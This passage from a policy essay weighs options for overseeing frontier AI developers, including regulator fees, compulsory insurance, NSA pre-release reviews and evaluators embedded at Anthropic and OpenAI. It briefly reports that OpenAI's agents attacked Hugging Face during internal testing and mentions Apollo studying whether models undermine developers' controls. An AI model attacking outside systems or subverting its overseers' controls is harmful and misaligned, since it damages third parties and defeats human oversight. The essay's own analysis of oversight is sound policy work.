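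The evidence on safety is mixed. The same 2002 report found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2008 Carpenter and two other colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their conclusion.

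Still, a drug company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take the application to a more lenient American agency. The industry as a whole can put pressure on the FDA, but a single company has much less power over it than a developer would have over a private regulator with two clients.

Frontier developers could also afford the fees. If an agency needed 100 specialists to oversee five developers, and each specialist cost as much as one at the British AI Security Institute, each developer would pay about £13 million a year. This is around half a percent of what the smallest developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI. The agency would also need the freedom to pay higher salaries, and Congress gave the FDA some of that freedom in 2016. But a president could still dismiss the agency's director, as happened at the American testing centre.

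### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance than let them choose a verifier. A verifier that passes a dangerous model may lose its licence, but an insurer that misjudges the model has to pay for the damage. LawAI also argues that insurers regulate their customers out of self-interest. Preventing accidents saves them money, as it did for the early fire and boiler insurers, and lets them attract customers with cheaper policies. Some car insurers, for example, install devices that monitor how their customers drive.

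Car insurers can set prices from millions of past claims, but AI insurers have few. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also reports that when insurers cover ordinary businesses that use AI, they can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security.

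Insurers should find it easier to see what their customers do in frontier AI. An insurer with one enormous client could refuse to sell a policy until its own engineers had inspected the models. The missing loss record is harder to deal with. Suppose a policy pays $10 billion after a catastrophe. The insurer should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but $100 million if it is 1 in 100. Five developers would need to go about 60 years without a catastrophe before insurers could rule out a chance of 1 in 100.

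Competition could make the price of insurance less accurate. If five insurers make honest but different guesses about the risk, the developer will probably buy from the one with the lowest guess, which is also the one most likely to have underestimated. Compulsory insurance gives insurers a strong reason to investigate the risk, but they would still need a method for measuring it.

Insurers have occasionally covered new technologies that had almost no accident record. In 1957, American insurers pooled their capital to offer $60 million of cover for each nuclear plant. The government promised up to $500 million more and limited the owners' liability to the combined $560 million.

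Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters itself. Developers of the largest models would have to join the programme, and the government would charge each one according to its risk. This would let officials reward safer developers directly. But officials would have to estimate the risks, so the government would need much of the expertise that private insurance is supposed to provide. Trout also concedes that neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential catastrophe.

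Developers could also sell the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe occurs, they lose some or all of their money. The government could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence. The money would already be in the fund, so victims would not depend on an insurer staying solvent. The bond's price could also change within hours of news about a model, although investors would be guessing from the same limited record.

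Hadfield and Freedman reply that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what. They see insurance as a complement to licensed verification, since insurers could charge verified developers less. A bill in Ohio would help by having courts presume that a developer verified by an IVO took reasonable care, unless the person suing proves otherwise. However, insurers would then value verification partly because it helps developers win lawsuits, even if it prevented few accidents.

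### Government review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wants the government to examine the most powerful models itself. He told an audience in November 2026 that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. For some risks, this is a good argument. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA) knows secret methods of attacking computer systems, and a private regulator can't test for methods it isn't allowed to know about.

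His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before their first release and after substantial changes. The agency would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

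If the agency missed its deadline, though, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose five developers each submit four new or substantially changed models a year, and one team of reviewers needs 30 days for each. The team could finish about 12 of the 20 reviews. The government would need a second team, or developers would release some models without a review.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government stop the release of an AI model. The bill would go much further than President Trump's order of 2 June, which asked agencies to set up voluntary reviews of up to 30 days and ruled out compulsory licensing.

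A developer that fails a review needs to know why. Amuse on X wants every assessor to give written reasons that a court or a rival evaluator could check. The NSA might struggle to do this because its reasons could be classified.

A review before release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when no customer had access to the models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, and that outside evaluators need to follow development from within the company.

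### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including desks, badges and company laptops, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment.

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other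 significant business with the developers they assess.

The nonprofit METR has a stronger claim to independence. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can remove information in a few categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

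Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers, and those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need its approval before they publish. An evaluator that hopes to move up has some reason to please Anthropic. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over publications as recently as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over full reports.

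OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
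| Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

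Apollo did secure the right to explain the limits on its work publicly. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This is useful because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

The teams are also very small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

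Even so, access of this kind can produce information that no government has published. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The project was separate from the embedded programme but relied on internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

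Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison leaves out the examiners' legal powers. A bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings, whereas METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, works there by invitation.

### What only government can do

Hadfield and Freedman argue that only government can set minimum requirements for every company, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw the licences of those who do the checking. They also warn that voluntary programmes can weaken support for binding rules by making companies look accountable. The White House accord of September 2026 seems to be an example. Its signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that the accord signalled no government regulation for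 now.

This is a strong reply to embedded evaluation as it exists today, but a much weaker one to a fee-funded agency, compulsory insurance or Gottheimer's reviews, because all of these would also be based on legislation. Against them, supporters of regulatory markets have to rely instead on the claim that competing private regulators would be more inventive.

Hadfield and Freedman's main precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees thousands of American brokerage firms under SEC supervision. FINRA charges the firms fees and can fine or expel them. But a brokerage that finds FINRA too strict generally can't move to a rival, so FINRA is better evidence for private expertise under public supervision than for a regulatory market.

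### Public tests and private testers

A government could also have a public institute design the tests and licensed private bodies run them. The British AI Security Institute already writes tests and gives away the software to run them. Private bodies would supply most of the labour, and competition on price would be less dangerous because none could save money by choosing an easier test.

Private bodies could still run the required tests carelessly, so the institute would need to repeat some of them. Suppose a private body runs 400 tests a year and does 10% of them badly. If the institute repeats 40 chosen at random and can recognize bad work, it has about a 99% chance of catching at least one bad test. Repeating 40 tests takes far fewer people than running all 400.

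The drawback is that if the institute overlooked a danger, every private body would overlook it too. To reduce this risk, the institute could pay prizes to private bodies that invented better tests. Prizes would also reduce the problem of copying, since the inventor would be paid before rivals began to use the test.

Embedded evaluation could also become a hybrid, in which the law gives evaluators a right of access, requires each developer to pay a fee, and lets a public agency choose which organization to send. METR and Apollo Research could then keep employing people who would not want to join the civil service, and developers could not dismiss the evaluators or limit whom they interviewed. Giving some of the evaluators security clearances, as the government does for defence contractors, would answer part of Gottheimer's objection to private testers.
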